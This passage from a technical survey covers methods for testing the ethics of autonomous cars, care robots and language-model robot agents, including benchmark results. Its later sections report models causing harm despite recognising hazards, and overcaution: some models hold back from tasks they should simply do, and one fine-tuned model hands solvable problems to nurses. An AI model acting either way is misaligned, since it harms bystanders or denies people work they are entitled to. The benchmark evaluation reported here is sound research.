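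Designers can avoid pricing a norm by stating it in logic and searching only among the policies that satisfy it. Makarova and Abbas do this for norms such as "reach the goal without entering a hazard, with a probability of at least 0.85". Their algorithm assumes that the designers know the MDP:

1. Find any policy that satisfies the norm.
2. In each state, calculate for every available action how likely the norm is to hold if the machine takes that action and then follows the current policy. Discard actions whose probability is below the threshold.
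3. Among the remaining actions, switch to the one with the highest value for the mission, if it is an improvement.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

The search must end because there are finitely many policies and every switch improves the policy. It is guaranteed to find only a local optimum, where no change to a single state's action would improve the policy without breaking the norm.

In a test with a robot on a six-state map, the algorithm stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, while a search through all policies found one with a value of 78.71. The two policies differ in the robot's actions in two of the states. Changing only the first action lowers the value to 14.64, and changing only the second does not raise it, so the algorithm never tries changing both.

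Makarova and Abbas let the program sometimes pick a permitted action at random to escape such dead ends. With the best setting, the program found the true optimum in 42 of 100 runs for a norm about avoiding a hazard. An engineer who gets a disappointing result should therefore repeat the search from several starting policies before concluding that the norm is the cause.

The published test for permitted actions also has a flaw. It compares the threshold with the probability in the state where the action takes place, but the norm has to hold from the start of the mission. Suppose a care robot must deliver medicine with a probability of at least 0.90. It gets through the first stage with a probability of 0.95, and its current action in the second stage always succeeds. A faster action there succeeds with a probability of 0.90, so it passes the test. Switching to that action lowers the probability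 for the whole mission to `0.95 · 0.90 = 0.855`, which breaks the norm. The proof assumes that this cannot happen. Designers can repair the algorithm by recalculating the probability from the starting state before they accept each change.

### When moral theories disagree

All these methods assume that someone has decided which ethical requirements apply. A planner can work with several moral theories at once when its designers are unsure which is right.

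In one version of a familiar ethics case, a care robot's patient will die without insulin, and the only insulin nearby belongs to a neighbour. The robot can take the insulin, which will certainly save the patient, or wait for an ambulance, which has a 90% chance of arriving in time. A theory that counts only deaths favours taking the insulin, while one that forbids taking other people's property favours waiting. The designers have 60% confidence in the first theory and 40% in the second.

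The simplest method weights the penalty for an action under each theory by the confidence in that theory. If a death counts as 10 and a theft as 1, the weighted penalty is `0.4 · 1 = 0.4` for taking the insulin and `0.6 · 0.1 · 10 = 0.6` for waiting, so the robot takes it. If a theft counts as 2, the penalty for taking it rises to 0.8 and the robot waits. Neither theory specifies how bad a theft is relative to a death, so the robot's choice depends on the scale the designers pick.

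Another method avoids the common scale by checking, for each possible outcome, whether the choice would be open to justified criticism in hindsight under either theory. If the robot takes the insulin, it is open to criticism under the second theory in every outcome. If it waits, it is open to criticism under the first theory only if the patient dies, which has a probability of 10%. A robot that minimises the chance of justified criticism therefore waits. But this method treats blame for a theft as just as bad as blame for a death, which most people would reject.

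Planning several steps ahead can sometimes remove the disagreement. The robot can call the ambulance and then ask the neighbour. If the neighbour agrees, the robot can use the insulin without breaking either theory's rule. If the neighbour refuses, the ambulance is still on its way.

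## Building the difficult scenarios

The care robot in the insulin example avoided a hard choice by asking the neighbour. A tester who always has the neighbour answer the door will never find out what the robot does when the neighbour is out. Most runs of an automated system are uneventful, so testers have to build the situations that could expose a fault.

| What makes the situation difficult | Example |
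|---|---|
| Someone comes to harm whatever the system does | A bus swerves into an automated car's lane on a bridge, and the car can hit either the bus or the side of the bridge |
| Ordinary operation divides risk between people | A car approaches a pedestrian crossing with a poor view and has to slow down by some amount |
| A rule conflicts with what a person needs or wants | An orientation watch alerts a nurse when its wearer gets lost, but this wearer does not want anyone told |
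| The designers did not plan for the situation | A woman pushes a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crossing |

The last example happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when Elaine Herzberg became the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Investigators found that the design of Uber's test car did not allow for jaywalking pedestrians. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, also describes the 2016 death of a Tesla driver whose car did not distinguish a white truck from the bright sky, and neither car had to choose between victims.

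### The argument over trolley-style dilemmas

The best-known difficult scenarios are forced choices. In Philippa Foot's original 1967 case, a trolley's brakes fail, and the driver must either continue and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, note that public and academic discussion has centred on how to program cars for accidents and whether cases like Foot's help with this.

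Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, doubts that a self-driving car could often face a trolley case, in which a collision is unavoidable but the car still has enough control to choose who is harmed. If the car's systems have failed, it probably cannot steer. If it is working and moving slowly, it can choose, but the harms are unequal because hitting a wall may only injure the passenger, while hitting a pedestrian may kill the pedestrian. At a speed high enough for the wall to kill the passenger, there is probably no time to choose. He presents this as a worry rather than a proof because it depends on engineering facts. He rejects the simpler objection that such cases are rare, since rare cases still occur in the long run and the software must do something when they do.

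Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, list three differences between trolley cases and real accidents. Several groups decide in advance how to program a car, whereas one person decides what to do with the trolley. Real accidents raise questions of legal and moral responsibility that the trolley case sets aside. The trolley driver also knows the outcome of each action, while a car has only probabilities. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* goes further and argues that using dilemmas to validate decision software misapplies thought experiments designed for another purpose.

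Some critics think the dilemma has a simple answer. Nyholm reports Rebecca Davnall's argument that if someone is within a working car's braking distance, braking hard is always the safest response. In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2021) concludes that a car should not swerve unless it can do so without putting others at risk, even if diverting the trolley is right. Hölzer also makes braking the default. If they are right, the tester need only check that the car brakes and stays in its lane.

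Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends trolley dilemmas by comparing them to the ideal gas law. No real gas is ideal, but the law still helps to explain how real gases behave. Likewise, an unrealistic case can show which features of an action matter morally. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. An automated car can brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but deflecting him away from the crowd. If reducing harm were all that mattered, the car would have to hit him. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, so something besides the amount of harm must matter, such as the difference between killing and letting die.

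He also answers the objection about uncertainty. A car that weighs probabilities still needs a value for each possible outcome, and trolley cases help settle those values. This reply is convincing only if an outcome keeps the same value when it becomes improbable. Anyone who thinks, as Nyholm and Smids do, that imposing a tiny risk differs in kind from killing will reject that assumption.

The two sides of the debate over trolley cases disagree less about testing than the titles of their papers suggest. Keeling says that trolley cases are not a programming tool and cannot settle the whole question. Himmelreich accepts that comparing two similar cases has helped philosophers find moral distinctions. By 2023 Nyholm had concluded that comparing real driving with trolley cases is at least indirectly useful, because listing the differences shows what matters on real roads.

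If the critics are right, a test set should include many ordinary crossings and left turns with uncertain outcomes. Himmelreich's main reason is that small risks add up across a fleet. If a slightly faster approach causes one extra injury per ten million crossings, a fleet that makes a billion crossings a year will injure 100 more people annually.

Keeling's view implies building a few pairs of cases that differ in one morally relevant feature. In a second version of the motorcyclist case, the car itself could be sliding towards the crowd, and steering into the motorcyclist would spare the crowd. A planner that hits the motorcyclist in both versions is probably counting only the number of victims. Geisslinger's planner would probably brake in the first version, but only because it calculates collisions with its own car and so leaves out the people the motorcycle would hit. A tester who saw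 only that result might wrongly conclude that the planner makes a moral distinction.

A test set should include both kinds of test, but engineers should report them separately. The ordinary situations can help estimate how often harm occurs, whereas nobody knows how often the skidding motorcyclist will appear.

### Writing scenarios by hand

An expert can write a scenario by hand by starting with a rule, an accident or a suspected weakness and describing a situation that would test it. This produces a small set of scenarios that stakeholders can read and debate. The set can cover every combination of exceptions to a single rule. For example, a rule with three true-or-false exceptions has eight combinations, and running all eight would have shown the rehabilitation robot giving another exercise to a patient in pain.

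Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes, makes this work faster. The tester writes a constraint, such as a cyclist between 10 and 20 metres ahead of the car, and Scenic fills in exact positions. Other software starts from existing documents. *TrafficAlign* (2026), a paper on generating traffic scenarios with language models, cites earlier programs that build tests from police reports and traffic rules.

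Handwritten scenario sets contain only what someone has imagined or recorded. Police reports add real accidents but leave out near misses, such as a cyclist who was frightened but rode home. Scenario authors who know what the system is supposed to do may also unintentionally write only situations in which its rules give a clear answer.

### Replaying recorded traffic

Recorded traffic includes behaviour that no scenario author would have invented. CommonRoad includes some recorded traffic, and each of its scenarios specifies the road, the movements of other road users, and a starting point and goal for the ego vehicle (the vehicle under test). Li and Okhrin replayed Waymo's recordings in the MetaDrive simulator, with the ego vehicle in place of one recorded car.

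The main weakness is that recorded vehicles do not react when the ego vehicle behaves differently from the driver it replaced. Suppose the recorded driver overtook a cyclist and another car followed. In the test, the ego vehicle stays behind the cyclist. The following car repeats its recorded movement and hits the ego vehicle from behind, although a real driver would have braked. A tester who counts this collision penalises the ego vehicle for being careful. Geisslinger's results at the strictest risk limit may contain the same error.

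Ignoring all rear-end collisions would also excuse a car that brakes hard for no reason. Testers can replace the recorded drivers with simulated ones who react, but the result then depends on how well the simulated drivers imitate people.

Recordings also contain few dangerous events. Most cyclists ride straight and most drivers pass them safely, so thousands of replays may not include a bend, a fast oncoming car and a wobbling cyclist together.

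### Varying one scenario: overtaking a cyclist

Testers can get that combination by varying the details of one situation. They usually describe the situation in words, then give each detail a range, and finally choose exact values for each run.

Suppose an automated car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road. Vehicles are coming the other way, and a bend limits the view. The ranges might be:

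| Detail | Range | Step | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between one oncoming vehicle and the next | 20–200 m | 10 m | 19 |
| Speed of oncoming vehicles | 20–50 km/h | 5 km/h | 7 |
| Speed of the cyclist | 5–20 km/h | 5 km/h | 4 |
| Length of road that the car can see | 20–200 m | 10 m | 19 |
| Size of the cyclist's wobble | 0–1 m | 0.1 m | 11 |
| Start of the wobble | Ten moments during the pass | – | 10 |

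The table leaves out the car's speed and the room it gives the cyclist because those are the decisions being tested. Its six details still give 1,111,880 combinations, which would take one computer about 129 days to run at ten seconds each.

Now suppose the car follows a simple program. It waits until an oncoming vehicle has gone by, and if it sees no other vehicle, it pulls out and passes at 30 km/h without ever turning back. To get from behind the cyclist to a safe place in front, it has to gain 25 metres on the bicycle. If the cyclist rides at u km/h and oncoming vehicles travel at w km/h, the distance it needs is

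`D = 25 · (30 + w) / (30 − u)`

Dividing by `30 − u` accounts for how long the pass takes. During that time, the car and the next oncoming vehicle approach each other at `30 + w`.

With a cyclist at 5 km/h and oncoming traffic at 50 km/h, D is 80 metres. If the next vehicle is 60 metres away and the car can see only 40 metres, it pulls out and there is a head-on collision unless someone brakes. If it can see 60 metres, it waits. If the next vehicle is 100 metres away, the car finishes overtaking in time. Collisions therefore happen only when the gap is longer than the distance the car can see but shorter than D, and a tester who used only very short and very long gaps would find none.

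If we ignore the wobble, there are 10,108 combinations of traffic and view, and 1,190 of them end in a collision. Only 65 of these collisions involve the slowest cyclist, while 713 involve the fastest, because overtaking takes 3.6 seconds when the cyclist is riding at 5 km/h and 9 seconds at 20 km/h. Suryana and colleagues use a road scenario with a cyclist at 5 km/h, so a tester who varied everything in it except the cyclist's speed would miss most of this program's faults.

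#### Reducing the number of runs

A common shortcut is to choose runs so that every pair of values occurs together at least once. This takes at least 361 runs here, because two of the details have 19 values each. These runs would probably include some collisions, but they would not show where the danger begins, because that depends on four details at once.

Searching for the boundary is more informative. The tester fixes the view at 20 metres and, for each of the 28 combinations of speeds, tries a gap in the middle of the range. The result shows which half contains the boundary. About five such steps locate it to within 10 metres, so all 28 combinations take about 140 runs.

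The wobble needs attention of its own because it can change what the car does. If the car reacts to a wobble by making the whole pass at 25 km/h instead of 30, the distance it needs rises from 80 to about 94 metres. A 90-metre gap that was safe is now too short, and the car hits the oncoming vehicle without touching the cyclist. Testing the wobble and the traffic separately would miss this collision.

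The tester can therefore take the shortest safe gap for each combination of speeds and try all 110 wobbles there. This adds 3,080 runs, for a total of about 3,220, which take nine hours instead of 129 days. The saving depends on a single boundary separating dangerous gaps from safe ones. A learned policy might fail at 70 metres, succeed at 90 and fail again at 110, so the tester should spend some of the time saved on random checks elsewhere.

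### Searching for likely failures

Real cyclists wobble repeatedly and irregularly. If a simulated cyclist can steer left, steer right or go straight every half second, there are 2,187 possible sequences of moves in 3.5 seconds and about 387 million in nine seconds. Adaptive stress testing searches such sequences for the most probable one that ends in a failure. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and their colleagues introduced it in 2015 for aircraft collision-avoidance software, and Mark Koren and others applied it in 2018 to an automated car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

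The method treats the surroundings as the decision-maker in a Markov decision process. The system under test stays fixed, while a learning program controls the cyclist and receives a score:

1. At each step, it adds the logarithm of the probability of the cyclist's movement. Improbable movements lower the score more.
2. If the run ends without a failure, it subtracts a large penalty, which is smaller if the run came close to one.
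3. If a failure occurs, it subtracts nothing further.

The most probable failure therefore gets the highest score. Suppose the cyclist rides straight with a probability of 0.9 at each step and steers towards the car with a probability of 0.05. Over seven steps, a collision that requires two movements towards the car is 324 times as likely as one that requires four. The search would score the first collision higher, and engineers should usually repair that failure first.

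The method requires a simulator, a probability for each disturbance and a definition of failure. It gives testers a short list of specific disturbance sequences that lead to failure, which they can replay. If the probabilities are wrong, the list will contain the wrong sequences. Finding no failures does not prove that the system is safe, and knowing the most probable failure is not enough to calculate the overall failure rate.

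In ethical testing, the definition of failure needs the most care. A search for collisions will never find a run in which the car terrifies a cyclist by passing too close without hitting them. The tester could count as a failure any pass closer than one metre, or any run in which the car transfers most of the risk to the cyclist.

### Generating scenarios with AI models

Since 2024, many researchers have used language models to produce scenarios from plain-language descriptions. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes several designs. ChatScene turns a description into a Scenic program. LLMTester takes scenarios from a database and has a language model modify them using expert knowledge and the results of earlier tests. It then scores the new scenarios for danger and variety to choose the next starting points. LLMScenario scores its output for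 realism and rarity.

Another framework in the survey, AED, combines generation with search. It uses a language model to write a reward function, then uses that function to train simulated road users to cause accidents. The tester doesn't have to write a separate reward function for each kind of failure, but a mistake in the generated one can direct the whole search towards the wrong behaviour.

More recent systems are designed to control the output better. *AGENTS-LLM* (2025) uses a group of language-model agents to make existing traffic scenes more challenging. *Chat2Scenic* (2026) looks up relevant material before writing a scenario and works in repeated rounds. *TrafficAlign* adapts the language models themselves to the task. The field has grown fast, and a second survey, *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025), covers the use of such models both to generate scenarios and to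 analyse them.

Describing scenarios in words lets an ethicist or a cyclist request one without programming it, but such descriptions are imprecise. "An oncoming car appears late" could mean 30 metres away or 70, and in the overtaking example the distance determines whether there is a collision.

A generator rewarded for danger may also produce situations no vehicle could handle, such as a lorry that appears five metres ahead at full speed. Engineers learn little about the car's decisions from such a collision. Unless they aim to test a forced choice, they should keep a scenario only if some available action would have avoided the harm.

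Variety in wording can also be misleading, since a thousand descriptions of overtaking may all involve a slow cyclist in good weather. To check for this, the tester can convert each generated scene back into the six details of the overtaking table and count the different combinations.

### People who live with a system for days

A nursing home resident may wear an orientation aid for months, whereas an overtaking manoeuvre lasts a few seconds. Testing prototypes on residents can harm them. *AI-Assisted Ethics?* (Schicktanz, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) reports that a system that guided people with dementia through washing their hands caused some of them only fear and anger. The paper therefore proposes simulating the people, the device and the building together.

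Their example, SimDem, is a flat virtual nursing home based on a real floor plan. Simulated residents walk to their destinations and sometimes lose their way. A smartwatch may detect this and tell the wearer which way to turn. After a set number of failed prompts, it calls a nurse. The probability of a wrong turn comes from a study of eight people with mild to moderate dementia. The designers choose how reliably the watch detects disorientation and how often its prompts help.

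The team ran the simulation 1,809 times and compared different numbers of failed prompts before a nurse is called. Their first safety score measured the share of time that a resident was disoriented. Calling a nurse at once scored as less safe than waiting for five failed prompts. This absurd result arose because the formula counted a resident as unsafe even with a nurse alongside. The team changed it to count only the time when a resident was disoriented and alone, and calling at once then scored as safer.

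This shows how a simulation can expose a bad formula. The team changed the formula because it had ranked the options implausibly, so this is not independent evidence for calling a nurse early. Schicktanz and colleagues say that their main aim is to develop and examine such formulas, and that choosing the best setting for a real watch would need a more realistic model.

The second score, called fairness, measures how much of the nurses' time is left for care other than showing people the way. Calling a nurse later improves this score but worsens safety. Every setting of the watch was safer than having no watch, because without it nurses had to notice lost residents themselves. However, the watch also gave the nurses more work.

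#### Putting numbers on confusion and dignity

SimDem treats a resident as either oriented or disoriented. A real resident may be slightly unsure, or may walk the right way while frightened. The watch can also misread the resident's state, so a simulation needs one variable for what the resident experiences and another for what the watch detects.

Dignity is harder to score, and the example does not score it. Schicktanz and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks a value cannot be quantified should show where a proposed formula goes wrong. This is a good way to find bad formulas, but a formula that survives the objections may still measure something other than the intended value, just as their "fairness" measures nursing time.

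Suppose a designer counts every call to a nurse as one loss of dignity. In the team's interviews, one group of people with dementia wanted directions but did not want the device to inform anyone else. Another group accepted tracking and alarms because they wanted to relieve their carers. Ten calls would give a resident from each group the same score, although the calls would go against only the first resident's wishes. It would be better to record each resident's calls, locked doors and public prompts alongside what that resident had agreed to, and let people judge the record.

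#### What changes after the first day

Suppose a resident gets lost four times a day, half of all prompts work, and the watch calls a nurse after five failed prompts. The watch then makes `4 · 0.5⁵ = 0.125` calls a day, or one every eight days. After some weeks the resident grows used to the prompts, and only one in five still works. The watch now makes `4 · 0.8⁵ ≈ 1.3` calls a day. In a home with 20 such residents, calls rise from 2 or 3 a day to about 26, and busy nurses may start to ignore them.

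The published example holds residents' preferences constant, but Schicktanz and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences change as dementia progresses and people gain experience with the device. Testing each walk separately would miss this change. Scenarios for care systems therefore need a history, including earlier prompts, refusals and staff shortages. Scenarios that test the care robots' rules about consent and repeated encouragement need a history for the same reason.

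### The ethical digital twin

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular real system. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (2022) proposed an "ethical digital twin", which engineers would run before release to predict ethical risks. In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) describe using such a twin during operation. It would receive live data, predict what the system is about to do and raise an alert before an unethical action takes effect.

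The technology lags behind the idea. Lu and colleagues give two examples, NVIDIA DRIVE Sim and rfPro, which are both driving simulators. They can reproduce a road and a vehicle, but someone still has to add the norms, the interests of the people affected and a way of scoring the results. SimDem has simple versions of these, but no live connection to a real home. Winfield's robots predicted the consequences of their actions while running, but the experiments involved only a few small robots near a hole.

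An engineer could combine these parts, but to predict when a resident will get lost, a live twin would have to track that resident's location all day, which some residents object to. Lu and colleagues also note that human-centred values are hard to measure, and a live connection does not make measuring them easier.

### Who and what is missing from the set

A large scenario set can still represent few people or places. Of the 683 scenarios that Tolksdorf and colleagues used, 80% were T-junctions. Suppose a planner fails in 20% of the motorway scenarios and 2% of all the others. Its average failure rate over the set would be 3.7%, which is far too low for someone who drives mostly on motorways. Li and Okhrin's recordings come from six American cities, so they contain no left-hand traffic and little evidence about country roads. SimDem's wayfinding data includes nobody with severe dementia.

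Recorded behaviour can also bring unfairness into a test. Himmelreich cites studies showing that drivers' willingness to yield varies by place and that they discriminate by pedestrians' age, race and income. If engineers reward a car for driving like the people in the recordings, it may learn to make some pedestrians wait longer. Pedestrians may also behave differently once they know a car will always brake for them, and no recording of human drivers can show this.

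The law adds another reason to compare neighbourhoods. In the United States, damages after a death depend partly on the income that dependents lose. Himmelreich points out that this gives manufacturers an incentive to make cars drive more carefully in rich areas. A tester can check whether a car does this by running the same crossing twice and changing only the neighbourhood.

Groups that are present in the scenarios can still be missing from the results. Hölzer's separate measurements of detection for different groups would reveal this, but they require labels, which can create further problems. Lu and colleagues warn that test data may itself raise fairness or privacy concerns, and suggest an ethical assessment of every test case.

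Engineers often report coverage, the share of listed combinations that they have tested. A tester using the overtaking table could claim 100% coverage without including a child on a bicycle, a tricycle or a cyclist towing a trailer. Cyclists, wheelchair users, residents and nurses can name some of the missing cases before anyone sets the ranges. Near-miss reports can supply others, if the people involved have somewhere to send them.

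## Scoring the runs and drawing conclusions from them

Each finished run leaves a log of positions, speeds and actions. Engineers can score this log in several ways, each of which can miss something.

| Score | How engineers obtain it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rule breaches | Count how often the system broke a written rule | Harm that no rule covers |
| Risk to each person | Estimate the probability and severity of harm for everyone present | Fear, lost privacy and other effects that injure nobody |
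| Risk to the worst-off person | Take the highest individual risk | Everyone else's risk |
| Gap between groups | Compare average risks over many runs, for example for people on foot and in wheelchairs | Whether a smaller gap means that one group is safer or that the other is less safe |
| Mission performance given up | Compare the system with a version that has no ethical limits | Who gained from the loss |
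| Human judgement | Ask people to watch recorded runs and rate them | Dangers that happened not to show in the recording |

Suppose two versions of a car's software overtake the same cyclist in simulation. Engineers estimate these injuries per million such passes:

| | Run A: squeezes past within its lane | Run B: crosses the double lines |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 5 | 3 |
| Car's passenger | 1 | 2 |
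| Oncoming driver | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 |
| Highest individual risk | 5 | 3 |
| Rule breaches | 0 | 1 |

Run A has a lower total risk and fewer rule breaches, but run B has a lower risk to the worst-off person. More simulation will not settle which run is better. Someone has to decide whether sparing cyclists two injuries justifies three more among people in cars. They should decide before seeing the results, because otherwise a manufacturer can pick whichever score favours its product.

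### Ranked norms in MoralityGym

Researchers who compare many training methods usually want a single number. Rosen and colleagues built MoralityGym for such comparisons, with 98 variations on the trolley problem set in small grid worlds. A simulated robot has to reach a goal while trolleys run towards people, animals or other robots. The robot can move, wait, pull levers and push others onto the track, and in some tasks it can sacrifice itself.

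Each norm has a score between 0 and 1 for how well the robot's policy satisfies it. The final score is a weighted average. The lowest-ranked norm has a weight of 1, and every higher norm has the weight

`(sum of all lower weights + 1) / β`

Here β is the smallest difference in a norm's score that the designers consider significant. With β = 0.01 and two norms, the weights are 200 and 1, so a gain of 0.01 on the first norm outweighs anything the robot can achieve on the second.

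In one task, a trolley is heading for five people. The robot can do nothing, pull a lever that sends the trolley towards three others, or push a bystander onto the track to stop it. The formula gives these scores under two rankings:

| Action | Deaths | "Do no personal harm" ranks first | "Minimise deaths" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
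| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The weights reproduce each ranking correctly, but the resulting scores are easy to misread. Under the first ranking, a robot that lets five people die scores 0.995 out of 1, and saving two lives adds only 0.002. Chance also affects the scores, because the software estimates each norm's score from 100 runs by default. A single push in those runs lowers the robot's score by about 0.01, five times what it gains by saving two people in every run. Readers therefore need the score for each norm as well as the total, and Rosen and colleagues report both.

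They tested four learners and a policy that acts at random, in 14 combinations of scenario and ranking.

| Learner | Lowest score | Highest score | Beat random choice in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral cost subtracted from the reward | 0.786 | 0.996 | 14 of 14 |
| Constrained policy optimisation, which restricts each update to the policy | 0.470 | 0.906 | 12 of 14 |
| Lagrangian method | 0.019 | 0.764 | 1 of 14 |
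| Mission reward only | 0.019 | 0.520 | 2 of 14 |
| Random choice | 0.051 | 0.955 | – |

Random choice scored 0.955 in one combination, so a high score alone is no evidence of moral judgement. The Lagrangian method did worse than random choice almost everywhere, although its purpose is to limit cost. But its cost limit was zero, which no policy can meet in a dilemma where somebody always dies. We can therefore conclude little from this result about how the method performs with a limit it can meet.

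### Scoring a path by people's reasons

Suryana and colleagues score a car's path by how well it suits each person affected:

`S = B · (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + wₙFₙ)`

F is a person's satisfaction with the path, from 0 to 1, averaged over the run. The weight w is that person's importance. The balance term B equals 1 when all the weights are equal and 0 when any person's weight is 0.

In their overtaking example, equal weights for the policymaker, driver and cyclist favoured the tightest pass over staying behind. The cyclist's formula helps to explain this odd result. At each moment it multiplies two parts:

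`safety = e^(−0.2·(d₀ − d))`, if the car's distance d is less than the distance d₀ the cyclist wants

`comfort = e^(−0.2·(t − t₀))`, if the car has been that close for a time t, longer than the tolerated time t₀

Otherwise each part equals 1. Suppose the cyclist wants cars to stay 5 metres away and tolerates a closer car for 5 seconds. In a run of 15 seconds, one car spends 2 seconds passing at 0.5 metres and is far away the rest of the time. Another follows 4 metres behind the whole time.

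| Cyclist's score | Close pass | Following |
|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Satisfaction at the worst moment | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Safety part at the worst moment | 0.41 | 0.82 |

The close pass is too brief to show in the average. Scoring each run by its worst moment does not help, because the formula rates ten seconds of unwanted company as worse than a car passing half a metre away. Following ranks higher only if safety is scored separately.

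Suryana and colleagues added the balance term, B, so that no one's reasons would be ignored. However, B depends only on the weights, so for any given set of weights it multiplies every path's score by the same number. It therefore cannot change which path scores highest, though it does show when the weights are uneven. With weights of 0.6 for the driver and 0.2 for each of the others, their formula gives B = 0.40. They report 0.487, which is what the formula gives without its denominator.

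The method may be more useful in reverse, with an examiner taking the path a car chose and working out which weights would make it the best one. Suryana and colleagues suggest that regulators could use their framework this way when approving a vehicle type, without seeing the manufacturer's source code. If only a very high weight on the driver's time explains the car's choices, the manufacturer has to justify that priority. The inferred weights may be imprecise, since a range of weights can favour the same path, and a small change near the edge of that range can make a different path the best one.

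### Robots driven by language and vision-language models

Some robots now make decisions using general-purpose language models or vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Developers can give these models written principles to follow, but these do not guarantee safe choices, so researchers also test how well the models judge physical danger. Early results were poor. In 2024, SafeAgentBench tested nine agents based on such models on hazardous household tasks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that the most cautious agent using GPT-4 rejected only 10% of the detailed hazardous tasks.

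*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (March 2025), the first paper in Google DeepMind's ASIMOV series, built dangerous situations from real scenes and hospital injury reports. Models that followed written rules generated from real-world data had the best alignment rate, 84.3%.

The second version came that September, from Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* It has three parts:

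- In 319 written scenarios, the model names the likely injury and judges what a proposed action would do to the risk. Three leading models of the time named the injury correctly in 92.3% of cases on average, but the best score for judging an action's effect was about 74%.
- In 287 generated videos, the model says when a robot could last have prevented an injury. The most accurate model was within 0.75 seconds of the human answer on average.
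- In 164 generated images, the model points to objects that a robot with stated limits may handle, such as a maximum load of 20 kg. Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

Five people answered the questions for each written scenario and video, and the team discarded cases where the five disagreed too much. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the disputed cases, which matter most in an ethical test.

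The newest ASIMOV test, ASIMOV-Agentic, appeared in July 2026. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands to a robot's control software, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when unsure. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google's new robot-planning model is better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. Google DeepMind develops both the ASIMOV tests and some of the models they are used to evaluate, so results from other groups are a useful check.

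#### Recognising danger and acting on it

*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on the dangers they recognise. The benchmark has 91 hazardous household scenes in a simulator. In one, the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat is in the path of the door. None of the hazardous tasks can be completed safely, so the robot should refuse. Twelve similar tasks without a hazard show whether a model can do the work at all.

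The team asked each of twelve vision-language models whether an instruction was risky, then separately gave it the same instruction while it controlled a robot arm. The table gives percentages for six of the models.

| Model | Called the task risky | Refused it for safety | Failed | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9 | 72.2 | 4.0 | 23.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 72.2 | 1.8 | 26.0 |
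| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0 | 56.8 | 4.0 | 39.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6 | 12.8 | 23.8 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5 | 8.4 | 22.0 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7 | 3.3 | 93.8 | 2.9 |

A model's answers about risk hardly predict its conduct. Ranking the models by harm also gives a different order from ranking them by refusal. Qwen3-VL-235B caused the least harm of the twelve models, but it almost never refused. It did little harm mainly because it could seldom do the tasks. Training can remove this accidental protection. After training on tasks without hazards, one robot-control model got better at the safe tasks, but its harm rate rose from 19.0% to 34.6%.

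A run counted as harmful if the robot created a dangerous arrangement, such as medicine within a baby's reach. The simulator does not model the injury that might follow. In about half of the harmful runs, the vision-language model's notes never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Adding a reminder that the people and animals in the images were living beings cut the overall harm rate from 37.4% to 30.4%.

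*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six responses, any of which can be right, depending on the task: proceed, refuse, ask for clarification, proceed with precautions, recover from a failure, or hand over to a person. A model passes a task only if it picks the right response, identifies any danger and proposes a workable next step. The best of 16 models, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.1% of 1,092 tasks with a single image and 61.5% of 540 tasks with a sequence of images. It was also too cautious, choosing another response in 49.2% of the single-image tasks where it should simply have proceeded.

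*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) criticises robot tests for being too concentrated in household simulators. Cui and colleagues add factories, clinics and public places, but they made all their scenes with a video generator.

### Circular tests

A test is circular when developers train a system to lower a cost and then call the system ethical because the cost is low. The low cost shows that the training worked, but not whether the cost measures the right thing.

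The best learner in MoralityGym trained on a cost built from the same norms and weights as the final score. This is a fair way to compare learning methods, but it does not show that the best learner behaves well by any other standard. Jindal and colleagues generated 200 more examples the same way they had made their image test and trained a Gemini model on them. The model then broke fewer limits than any other they tested. It may have learned to respect a robot's limits or just what this kind of generated picture looks like. Photographs from real workshops would help to determine which.

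A model's main score can improve while its performance on a separate measure gets worse. Cui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on examples from their own production process. Its pass rate rose from 37.3% to 52.2% on single images and from 13.1% to 27.4% on sequences. But among sequences where it should have proceeded, it held back in 71.9%, up from 47.4%. It also handed people problems that the robot could have solved itself. A care home that chose this model by its pass rate would get a robot that often calls a nurse unnecessarily.

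Scoring can also become circular when a model under test helps to check the reference answers. GPT-6 Astra helped to review those for EmbodiSafety and was then one of the models tested. Human experts settled the disagreements, and when three other experts relabelled 320 examples without seeing the reference answers, their majority label matched in more than 90% of cases. The model's advantage, if any, is probably small, but using a reviewer that was not being tested would have avoided this risk.

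Developers have several remedies:

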